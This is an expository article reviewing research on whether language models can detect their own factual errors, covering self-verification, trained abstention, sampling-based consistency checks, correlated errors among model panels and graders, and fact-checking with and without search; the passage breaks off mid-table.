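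Writing more doesn't help by itself. When the researchers told Llama 2 70B Chat to think step by step, it listed more than twice as many wrong names, and the share of names that were correct fell from 12% to 8%.

Biographies from PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web, scored 61.6% overall, well below the 71.4% that Llama reached from memory with factor-and-revise. But PerplexityAI did better on very rare facts, and questioning a draft can't bring out a fact the model never learned.

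### Copying an error and remembering it

Once a draft says "Boston", the model is more likely to write "Boston" again. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) also found that the 14 open models it tested corrected an error less often when it appeared in their own output than when somebody else supplied it. The average "blind spot" was 64.5%, which means they corrected their own text roughly a third as often. Making the models continue with a word that signals a correction reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so they had the knowledge to correct these errors but didn't use it.

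*Cross-Context Review* (2026) takes the blind spot as a reason to have models review their work in a new session, where the draft looks like outside text. It doesn't measure whether a new session removes the blind spot.

Hiding the draft keeps the model from copying it, but the model still answers from the same weights. If those weights favour a wrong answer, the model is likely to give that answer again.

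*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to name the US president at the time of the first *Peanuts* cartoon. In its draft, the model answered Dwight D. Eisenhower. When it was then asked, in a new question, which leader was in office in the year the strip first appeared, it correctly answered Harry S. Truman. The error was a semantic illusion, since rewording the question corrected it.

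The other draft concerns the Volvo B58 bus, which Gemma 2 9B confused with a BMW engine. Without seeing a draft, Gemma named BMW as the manufacturer with a probability of 76%. If it drafts "BMW" and then answers the same question in a separate prompt, it will repeat the error about three times in four. A yes/no check would be worse, because Gemma gave a 94% probability that "BMW" was correct. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the general point that Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers without outside data.

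*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on wrong answers to medical image questions. Each model judged answers from all six, in fresh contexts that did not name the author. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a model that accepts 30% of comparable errors from other models would accept about 50% to 79% of its own.

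This needn't be favouritism, because a model may know the right answer to some questions that other models got wrong, but its own errors come from questions it couldn't answer. Some of these errors may also come from misreading an image rather than from memory.

### What a self-check is worth

The value of a check depends on how many wrong answers get through it. Suppose a model keeps the drafts it accepts and discards the rest. Let

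- *p* be the share of drafts that are right,
- *a* be the share of right drafts that the model accepts, and
- *b* be the share of its own wrong drafts that it accepts.

Out of all drafts, a share *pa* are right and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*b* are wrong and accepted. Therefore

share of accepted answers that are right = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The effect of the check is easier to see in the ratio of right to wrong answers. Before the check, the ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*). Afterwards it is

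(*p*/(1 − *p*)) × (*a*/*b*)

So the check multiplies the ratio by *a*/*b*. If the model accepts right and wrong drafts equally often, the check reduces the number of answers without changing the ratio.

The next table uses invented numbers. A model writes 1,000 drafts, 600 of them right, and accepts 90% of the right ones.

| Share of wrong drafts accepted | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of kept answers that are right |
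|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 540 | 40 | 93% |
| 30% | 540 | 120 | 82% |
| 60% | 540 | 240 | 69% |
| 90% | 540 | 360 | 60% |

Accepting more of the right drafts can't make up for a high *b*. In the third row, a model that accepted every right draft would keep 600 right answers and 240 wrong ones, so 71% would be right instead of 69%. Since *a* can't exceed 100%, the check can multiply the ratio of right to wrong answers by at most 1/*b*, but lowering *b* can raise that ratio without limit.

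We can apply the formula to Llama's easier lists if we assume that the two-step version only removed names. It kept 64% of the correct names and 23% of the wrong ones. Since 17% of the names were correct at the start, the formula gives 36%, which matches the reported result.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, measured all three quantities for single facts. They asked Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether that answer was correct. Gemma answered 75.5% of the questions correctly, and it accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. By the formula, about 82% of the accepted answers were right, six points more than before the check. Even if Gemma had accepted every right answer, the share would have been about 82%.

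Gemma rejected only about 9% of its answers, but roughly 84% of the rejected answers were wrong. A user should therefore take a rejection seriously but give little weight to an approval.

In a second test, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write three kinds of false answer to 1,929 of the questions. The prompts attributed every answer, including Gemma's own, to "the candidate".

| Wrong answer | Accepted by Gemma |
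|---|---|
| Its own | 59% |
| Plausible and closely related | 31% |
| On the same topic but clearly wrong | 11% |
| Unrelated | 2% |

The gap between the first two rows again comes from the questions involved. Gemma could answer most of them, so the planted errors it judged were often on questions it could get right. Its own errors came only from questions it had missed. Even plausible planted errors are therefore a poor guide to how well a model will check its own answers.

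### Second attempts without outside help

A model that checks its own draft may have to replace a wrong answer as well as reject it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again, for up to two rounds. They used school mathematics problems, multiple-choice common-sense questions and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. The models answered the HotpotQA questions from memory.

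| | Mathematics | Common sense | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9% | 75.8% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3.5, after two reviews | 74.7% | 41.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5, stopped once right | 84.3% | 89.7% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5% | 82.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4, after two reviews | 89.0% | 80.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4, stopped once right | 97.5% | 85.5% | 59.0% |

Reviewing lowered accuracy in every case except the rows marked "stopped once right". In those rows, the researchers used the true answers to end the process as soon as the model was correct, as some earlier studies had done. Accuracy could only rise because the model could not replace a right answer. In multiple choice, a request to try again also reveals that the last option was wrong.

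HotpotQA is the closest of the three to checking facts from memory, but the test used only 100 questions, so GPT-4's drop was six questions. Huang and colleagues left it out of their analysis of changed answers because the sample was so small. They suggest that GPT-3.5 did so badly on the common-sense questions because the wrong options often look relevant and a request to review the answer can push the model towards one of them.

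*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no major study in which prompting alone let a model correct itself on general tasks under fair conditions. Some apparent successes used the true answers. Others began with a weak prompt, and the review only added instructions that the prompt should have included. Models could revise well when they had reliable feedback, but they couldn't produce it themselves.

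The survey treats Chain-of-Verification as an exception because its tasks can be split into easier questions. For example, listing politicians born in New York is harder than saying where one politician was born. A question about a single birthplace can't be split this way, so checking the answer means asking the same question in different words. Success on lists and biographies is therefore weak evidence that the method can correct an isolated fact.

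Kamoi and colleagues also point out that tests of search-based correction are often unfair. If a system may search while checking its draft, the comparison should include a system that searches before writing one.

Later results are somewhat better for single facts. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to judge its own answer, then asked it for the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma judged nearly all its right answers to be correct, which limited the kind of harmful changes that Huang and colleagues saw. But the prompt for the first answer forbade reasoning, while the second answers often contained some. Reasoning helps models recall stored facts, so it may account for part of the gain.

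Gemma changed 856 of its 1,764 wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. That share was about the same whether or not Gemma had rejected its first answer. Noticing an error and knowing the correct answer are separate abilities. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. It also proposes that stronger models make fewer shallow mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder for them to correct. If that is right, better models won't necessarily be better at correcting themselves.

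Gemma's verdicts used some information beyond what had produced the answer. Among its wrong answers, the probability of the answer's tokens predicted which ones it would reject no better than chance (a ROC-AUC of 48%). Its stated confidence was a better predictor, at 74%. A probe reading the model's activity immediately after the answer, before the request for a verdict, predicted the verdict with a ROC-AUC of 99% over all answers, so the model seems to evaluate an answer as soon as it processes it. The same kind of probe was much worse at predicting which changed answers would be correct, at 61%.

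In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied whether self-checks work better on material the model saw in training. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. Some of their multiple-choice questions came from text in that data, and others concerned events after March 2025. They kept only the newer questions that three OLMo 2 models had failed every time in open-ended form. The table gives the results for the 32B model without step-by-step reasoning. The last column is calculated from the first.

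| Questions | Answers right | Verdicts right | Best constant verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic text from training | 83.0% | 83.8% | 83.0% |
| Web text from training | 80.2% | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| Later news quiz | 43.6% | 54.8% | 56.4% |
| Later current events | 43.8% | 53.5% | 56.2% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model judges its answers reliably on material it has seen and does no better than chance on material it hasn't. The conclusion about unseen material seems right, and step-by-step reasoning didn't help, as the verdicts on later events were still only 49% to 50% accurate. The conclusion about training material is doubtful, because the model's verdicts there were about as accurate as approving every answer would have been. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't account for the balance of right and wrong answers. Balanced accuracy would have shown whether the model could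 tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Training the check into the model

A developer can also train a model to check itself instead of prompting it to do so each time. In February 2026, Altinisik and colleagues introduced VeriFY, which teaches a model to check its first answer in writing and abstain if the check contradicts that answer.

The training examples came from the 87,622 training questions in the trivia dataset TriviaQA. For each question, the model to be trained gave an initial answer, and a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote a checking question. The smaller model answered the checking question without seeing its initial answer. It then answered the original question again, this time seeing the checking question and its own reply to it. Gemma 3 27B judged whether the two answers to the original question agreed. If they did, the example ended with the answer. If they didn't, it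 ended with a statement that the model lacked the knowledge to answer.

The researchers tried nine kinds of checking question. For example, if a model gives Toronto as the capital of Canada, a rephrased question asks which city is the seat of the national government, and an inverse question asks which country has Toronto as its capital. Another kind asks where Parliament would be if Toronto were the capital. Rephrasing gave the best balance between avoiding errors and keeping right answers. Combining different kinds helped up to about four, the number they used in the main experiments.

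Training on these examples has an obvious risk. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce the text it trains on, and many of the examples contain false answers. VeriFY therefore leaves those answers out of the training loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = −Σ log *P*(token | all earlier text), summed over tokens in stages without a false answer

In minimal masking, the model still reads the false answers, so it can learn how to respond to them. Span masking is stricter and also leaves out everything before the last false answer.

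Altinisik and colleagues trained eight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows the results on TriviaQA test questions with span masking, as shares of all questions. The last column gives the share that the original model answered correctly but the trained model refused to answer.

| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Right answers now refused |
|---|---|---|---|
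| Gemma 2 2B | 58.5% → 55.5% | 40.8% → 19.6% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0% → 74.7% | 22.0% → 10.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.1% → 51.7% | 42.8% → 10.4% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8% → 70.9% | 23.1% → 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.5% → 52.2% | 40.5% → 19.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1% → 61.1% | 32.2% → 10.5% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5% → 62.4% | 21.4% → 12.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% → 75.8% | 14.8% → 9.7% | 5.3% |

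Wrong answers fell by between a third and three quarters. The share of right answers fell by 1 to 6 percentage points. This drop is smaller than the last column might suggest, because the trained models also got some questions right that the original models hadn't. Gemma 3 4B was right on 83% of the questions it answered, up from 57%.

A simpler method trains a model to refuse the questions it previously got wrong. With Gemma 3 4B, this reduced wrong answers slightly more than VeriFY did, to 8.1%, but it also reduced right answers to 41.1%, about ten percentage points lower than with VeriFY.

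The results are less clear about masking. Five of the eight models gave fewer wrong answers when trained without masking, though they should have given more if training on false answers made models repeat them. Gemma 2 2B, for example, answered 13.2% of questions wrongly without masking and 19.6% with span masking. It also gave fewer right answers without masking, so masking seems mainly to make models more willing to answer.

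VeriFY also reduced errors on other sets of questions, but with a greater loss of right answers. On HotpotQA, Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers fell from 46.7% to 25.9%. Its right answers fell from 37.0% to 30.8%, a loss of about a sixth, compared with 3% on TriviaQA.

Training on examples from one family of models did little to make a model from another family more cautious. When Qwen2.5 3B trained on examples from Gemma 2 2B, 57.8% of the answers it gave were right, the same as before training. This makes sense if a model has to learn which of its own memories are unreliable, since Qwen can learn little about those from Gemma's mistakes.

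The model trained with VeriFY writes the whole check as one continuous text, so its first answer is in its context when it answers the checking question. This is also true of the joint version of Chain-of-Verification, and the model could again copy its first answer. VeriFY also discards some successful corrections. In the *Peanuts* example, the model reached the right answer, Truman, but the training example ends with a refusal because the model's two answers disagreed.

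A more serious gap is that VeriFY's training contains no examples of how to handle a wrong answer that the model repeats. Altinisik and colleagues kept an example only if the first answer was right and the last one agreed with it, or if the first answer was wrong and the last one differed. They therefore discarded every case in which the model gave the same wrong answer twice. If a model wrongly answers "BMW" both times, the answer passes the check, and VeriFY teaches the model to give it.

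## Agreement between repeated answers and between models

A model that names BMW twice passes VeriFY's check, but asking it more times might expose the error. A model should state a fact it has learned well nearly every time, while invented answers should vary, as DeepSeek-V3's birthdays for Adam Kalai did. Checks based on this difference don't need search results or access to a model's internal activity.

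### Comparing a text with twenty others

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, introduced an early check of this kind. It has four steps:

1. The model writes a text with the randomness turned down, so that it mostly picks its most probable words.
2. It responds to the same prompt 20 more times with the randomness turned up.
3. For each sentence in the first text, a language model reads each of the 20 samples and says whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.
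4. The average is the sentence's suspicion score. A sentence that five of the 20 samples support, and the others don't, scores 0.75.

The researchers had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators found that 73% of the 1,908 sentences were at least partly wrong. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flags that were correct, averaged over all cut-offs.

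| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 73% | 27% |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83% | 54% |
| Comparison with 20 samples | 93% | 67% |
| Comparison with a Wikipedia paragraph | 94% | 73% |

GPT-3's own samples were almost as useful for finding false sentences as the opening paragraph of the real article. But GPT-3 invented a great deal, and some passages had nothing to do with the real person. Errors are probably easier to find in such text than in the output of a model that is usually right.

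### Counting meanings instead of words

Two answers can differ in wording and still agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore sort answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. They sample ten answers to a question and put two in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model decides. Then they calculate

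semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*. (The full version weights answers by the model's probabilities, but simple counts work about as well.) The result is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differ.

Suppose we ask a model ten times who supervised the doctorate of an obscure Italian physicist, and it invents six different names. We then ask it ten times where John F. Kennedy Jr. was born, and it answers Boston every time, though not always in the same words.

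| Question | Answer | Count | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Carlo Venturi | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Supervisor | Mario Rossetti | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Supervisor | Luigi Ferrante | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Supervisor | Paolo Conti | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Supervisor | Enzo Marchetti | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Supervisor | Aldo Ricci | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Birthplace | Boston | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |

The entropy is 1.70 for the supervisor answers and 0 for the birthplace answers. A cut-off of 0.5 would flag the invented names but accept the wrong birthplace, "Boston". No cut-off can separate "Boston" from the correct answer, because ten answers of "Washington" would also score 0. SelfCheckGPT has the same problem, since with these ten answers as its samples it would give "Carlo Venturi" a score of 0.7 and "Boston" a score of 0. Drawing more samples won't help if they are all "Boston" too.

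Many errors fall between these extremes. Gemma 2 9B gave BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58 with a probability of 76%, so ten answers might include eight for BMW and two for other companies. If those two answers name different companies, the entropy is 0.64, and whether the test detects the error depends on the cut-off.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models and five sets of questions. Its average ROC-AUC was 79%, compared with about 70% for asking the model whether its answer was true and 69% for a probe. These figures count every wrong answer, including those a model repeats. Farquhar and colleagues say the method is meant for arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, and not for consistent errors learned from training data. As Kim, Gal and colleagues use the word, however, a confabulation can be the same every time.

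Some confusions between similar things make a model's repeated answers vary. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a closely related one, G12D. The method can also group answers incorrectly. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method put the two dates in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

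### Errors that come back every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors like the Boston example. They call a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. The table shows ROC-AUCs from their results, averaged over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions. They trained the probes on one set of questions and tested them on the other.

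| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 88% | 46% |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 75% | 56% |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 79% | 66% |
| Probe | 89% | 75% |
| Probe, plus a probe on a second model | 92% | 83% |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here, because Tan and colleagues selected errors that show no variation. It falls below 50% because some correct answers vary and therefore look more suspect than the errors. The probe's result is more informative, because the definition of these errors does not involve the model's internal activity. Self-consistent errors were also harder for the probe to distinguish from correct answers, much as other detectors performed poorly on wrong answers that depend strongly on the name in the question.

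Tan and colleagues found that, among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied across repeated answers, but about as many that stayed the same, or slightly more. If this pattern continues in newer models, agreement tests will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

A model can give a wrong answer with certainty even when it can produce the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then put a short text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project. By the paper's counts, models got roughly 2% to 20% of these questions wrong with the added text, depending on the model, the questions and the text. These errors are semantic illusions, since the models answer the same questions correctly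 without the added text.

Between 10% and 40% of them were high-certainty errors, meaning that the model's certainty was above the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. For example, a Mistral chat model had earlier given Scholastic, the American publisher, as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, but then named J.K. Rowling with a probability of 99%. Not every example is a clear error, since a Gemma model named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*, which is wrong for the original series but right for the 2018 remake.

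Chat training seems to make a model's certainty a worse guide to whether its answer is correct. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 50%, while about 20% of the chat version's had a probability of at least 90%. The high-certainty errors tended to recur on the same questions when the introductory text changed, so they are unlikely to be noise. Of three methods for detecting these errors, counting the distinct answers among repeated samples missed the most. This fits the earlier finding that detectors flag expressed doubt more readily than confident errors.

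Telling the model that it is wrong may not correct the error either. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) describes high-confidence errors that persist even when the model is given evidence against them.

### When two models are both wrong

A second model may not share the first one's mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore added a probe on a second model. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best second model was a larger one from a different family.

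Other research is less encouraging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards to count how often two models picked the same wrong option when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
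| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more on wrong answers if they came from the same company, had a similar size or shared a basic design. But pairs of accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers allowed for these similarities. On HELM, their regression predicts 60% agreement on wrong answers for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. This may be partly because accurate models mostly miss questions with an especially tempting wrong option.

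More recent results vary widely. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which also counts cases where only one of the two models is wrong. By that measure, four pairs of models ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% on difficult science questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 models missed, and on some of them all 37 gave the same wrong answer.

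These rates can't be compared directly with the 9.6% for Qwen and Llama. That figure includes questions that Llama answered correctly, and it counts only errors that Llama repeated in every sample. The questions were also open-ended, so they allowed many more wrong answers than a list of options does. Two models will probably agree if they both link the Kennedys with Boston, but they will probably give different answers if they both have to invent a dissertation title.

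Shared errors distort grading. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high because their errors counted as correct wherever they matched errors in the key. More accurate models scored too low because some of their correct answers were marked wrong where the key was wrong.

### A panel of three

A majority vote among models corrects fewer mistakes when the models tend to err together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested a panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models chose the better of two responses for 400 prompts, and each was right about 92% of the time. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.56, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together.

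We can estimate how this affects a vote on whether a claim is true. Suppose each of three models gives a wrong verdict on 8% of claims. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.08³, or 0.05%, and the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.08² × 0.92, or 1.8%. Now suppose the three models share a single verdict on 56% of claims and judge the other 44% independently. Each model is still wrong 8% of the time, but any two now have an error correlation of 0.56. The chance that all three are wrong becomes 0.56 × 0.08 + 0.44 × 0.08³, or 4.5%.

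| Outcome | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 77.9% | 85.8% |
| Two right, one wrong | 20.3% | 8.9% |
| One right, two wrong | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| All three wrong | 0.05% | 4.5% |
| Majority wrong | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 0.07% | 5.0% |

A unanimous verdict would be wrong about once in 1,500 cases if errors were independent, and about once in 20 if they were correlated. Real errors needn't follow this all-or-nothing pattern, but the actual panel's majority was wrong on 6.7% of the pairs, which is much closer to the right-hand column.

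Researchers often express the loss as an effective number of judges:

effective judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average error correlation. For this panel, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. As the panel grows, the number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no panel could be worth more than about 1.8 independent judges.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar loss with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the study scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single model matched the panel on one dataset and beat it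 on two others. Some answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings on which people also disagree, so the figures for plain facts could differ.

On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting didn't reliably select the right answer.

Using models from different companies doesn't prevent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. Mixing strong and weak models helped more, since the correlation between the two groups was only 0.07. A mixed panel of 11 models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the panel of three, because weaker models also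 make more errors. A different kind of grader may also make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models together gave the same wrong answer as a specialised grading model on 73 of its 84 confident errors.

### Graders that cannot answer the question

A second model can also grade an answer without giving its own. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether this works when the grader can't answer the question itself. They collected 1,200 responses to questions about finance, mathematics and reasoning, and people marked each one correct or incorrect. Five models then graded the responses. The table shows how well they agreed with the human verdicts, measured by kappa, where 0 is chance agreement. "Could answer" means the grader had answered the question correctly itself.

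| Grader | Could answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, no reference | Could answer, human reference | Couldn't answer, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

Without a reference answer, four of the five graders did much worse on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. A correct reference written by a person removed most or all of that gap. With such a reference, the small Qwen model also agreed with people more often than GPT-4o did when GPT-4o used its own answers as references.

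Having a grader write its own reference helps only if the reference is right. When graders chose the better of two responses, writing a reference raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.51 to 0.78 on questions it could answer, but lowered it from 0.28 to 0.14 on those it couldn't. A wrong reference can be worse than none. On questions GPT-4o could answer, deliberately wrong references cut agreement from 0.46 to 0.21, while references from unrelated questions did no clear harm. GPT-4o's answers worked about as well as human-written ones once people had confirmed they were correct.

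Many of these questions require calculation, so the results may not carry over exactly to names and dates, which a grader can't work out.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar benefit from references. In one test, a judge's balanced accuracy was 64.5% with no help, 85.2% with relevant background knowledge and 91.9% with a reference answer. Part of the gain comes from correct answers simply repeating the reference. A reference can make judgments worse when many answers are acceptable. Graders without a reference also tend to be generous. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that models' ratings changed from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale, because most responses look good on their own.

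### What disagreement is worth

Disagreement between answers is a useful warning, even though agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is right. In tests by Tan and colleagues, semantic entropy separated errors that varied from correct answers with an average ROC-AUC of 88%. Unlike a probe, it also needs no examples of true and false answers, which helps when the topics of the claims aren't known in advance.

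A panel can be useful in the same way. In the example with correlated errors, the other two models share just over half of any one model's mistakes, and the remaining 44% produce a disagreement. The panel would disagree on about 10% of all claims, so a person or a search tool would have to investigate only those.

The main drawback is computing time. Semantic entropy requires ten answers instead of one and up to 90 judgements about whether one answer implies another. SelfCheckGPT requires 20 extra texts and, for a passage of eight sentences, 160 comparisons. Versions that use less computation are only slightly less accurate. With four samples instead of 20, the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's scores for whole passages and human scores fell from 0.78 to 0.76. Replacing ChatGPT with a small model trained to detect contradictions lowered it to 0.74.

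Long texts take more work to check because two biographies may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split a biography into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, much like the targeted questions in Chain-of-Verification, and sampled three new answers to each question. On 150 claims that GPT-4 made about 21 little-known people, this method detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

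Farquhar and colleagues also suggest using high entropy to decide when to search for evidence. This would avoid searches for facts that the model recalls reliably. But if a model always wrongly answers "Boston" when asked where Kennedy was born, its entropy would be low and it would never look up the answer.

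## Checking real claims from memory and with search

Most of the tests so far used trivia questions or false claims that researchers made by changing a name or number. Fact-checkers check claims such as a politician's statement or a rumour on social media. These often concern recent events, and some are only partly true.

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested Qwen3-14B on 2,554 real claims from AVeriTeC that fact-checkers had found true or false. Without any evidence, the model was right on 71.0% of them, only slightly more than the 67.9% it would have got by rejecting every claim. It rejected 85% of the false claims but accepted only 42% of the true ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 63%. This tendency to reject claims is the opposite of affirmation bias. Phi-4, a Microsoft model of the same size, accepted even fewer true claims, 28%. Perhaps claims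 that attract fact-checkers sound doubtful even when they are true.

Lu and Setiawan then replaced the names in the claims with placeholders. Qwen's accuracy fell only to 67.8%, but the share of true claims it labeled true fell to 13%. For example, it labeled the claim that Russia had developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19 as true with certainty, then labeled it false with equal certainty once placeholders hid "Russia" and "COVID-19". Lu and Setiawan conclude that the names had helped the model recall how events turned out.

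That is probably right for many claims, but hiding the names also removes information that any checker would need. To allow for this, they ran the same test on GPT-2 XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before nearly all the events. It accepted more true claims when the names were hidden. But GPT-2 XL is much weaker and was right on only 61% of the original claims, so it is a poor guide to how a stronger model reacts to missing information.

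### Local news and invented events

A model can also decline to give a verdict. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM-4 write 92 news stories with deliberate errors, such as a wrong date for a tennis final. They split the stories by hand into 1,337 atomic claims and had both models judge them. The stories were artificial, but many of the claims concerned real people, places and events.

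On the 697 claims from its own stories, GPT-4o judged 50% correctly and 5% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the other 45%. GLM-4 gave no verdict on 57% of the same claims. Llama 3.1 also answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of the claims that researchers asked it to judge directly in tests of HerO, a fact-checking system that uses it.

GPT-4o did much worse on local news, failing on 80% of claims from local stories compared with 39% from national or international ones. A missing verdict or a wrong reason counted as a failure. One local claim was about the venue of a free rave in Watertown, Massachusetts, which few websites are likely to have covered. Both models also did better on lasting facts than on events. Aryna Sabalenka's Belarusian nationality, for example, holds for years and appears in many documents, while a claim about where one match took place concerns a single occasion.

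GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 87% of the true claims but only 39% of the false ones. Most of the gap comes from missing verdicts. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 56% of the false claims and accepted only about 5% of them. Among the claims it gave a verdict on, it was right on 97% of the true ones and 88% of the false ones. Yao and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because true statements are more likely to appear in training text. Many of the false claims also described events that never happened, and people rarely write that an event did not take place, so a model has little evidence to refute them.

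### What memory lacks and what it gets wrong

A model can't check a claim from memory if the claim is about an event that happened after its training text ends, or a fact that nobody had written down before training. Reasoning longer, answering ten times or reading its internal activity with a probe won't help, so the model can only search or abstain.

Other facts were in the training text, but they appeared too rarely or the model mixed up the entity with a similar one. The model may then give a wrong answer based on a related association instead of abstaining. It may abstain when asked about an unfamiliar rave in Watertown, but accept the false claim that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston because it links the Kennedys with that city.

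The two problems can also occur together. A model that has never read about this year's tennis final may remember last year's final and give that date or winner instead. Something similar may have happened with the Billboard chart, where models were worse at rejecting songs that had held the same position a week earlier or later.

A remembered verdict on a claim can also go out of date. Lu and Setiawan give the example of the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. In 2020 Facebook removed posts that repeated it, but it allowed them again in May 2021, when the idea of a laboratory leak was getting serious attention. A model trained on text from 2020 would probably treat the question as settled.

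### What search adds

Search can fill both kinds of gap. Yao and colleagues used each of the 697 claims from GPT-4o's stories as a Google query and gave GPT-4o the titles and short extracts of up to five results. The table shows the results for the 165 true and 532 false claims, calculated from the study's counts. A few of the verdicts counted as right had faulty reasons.

| | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
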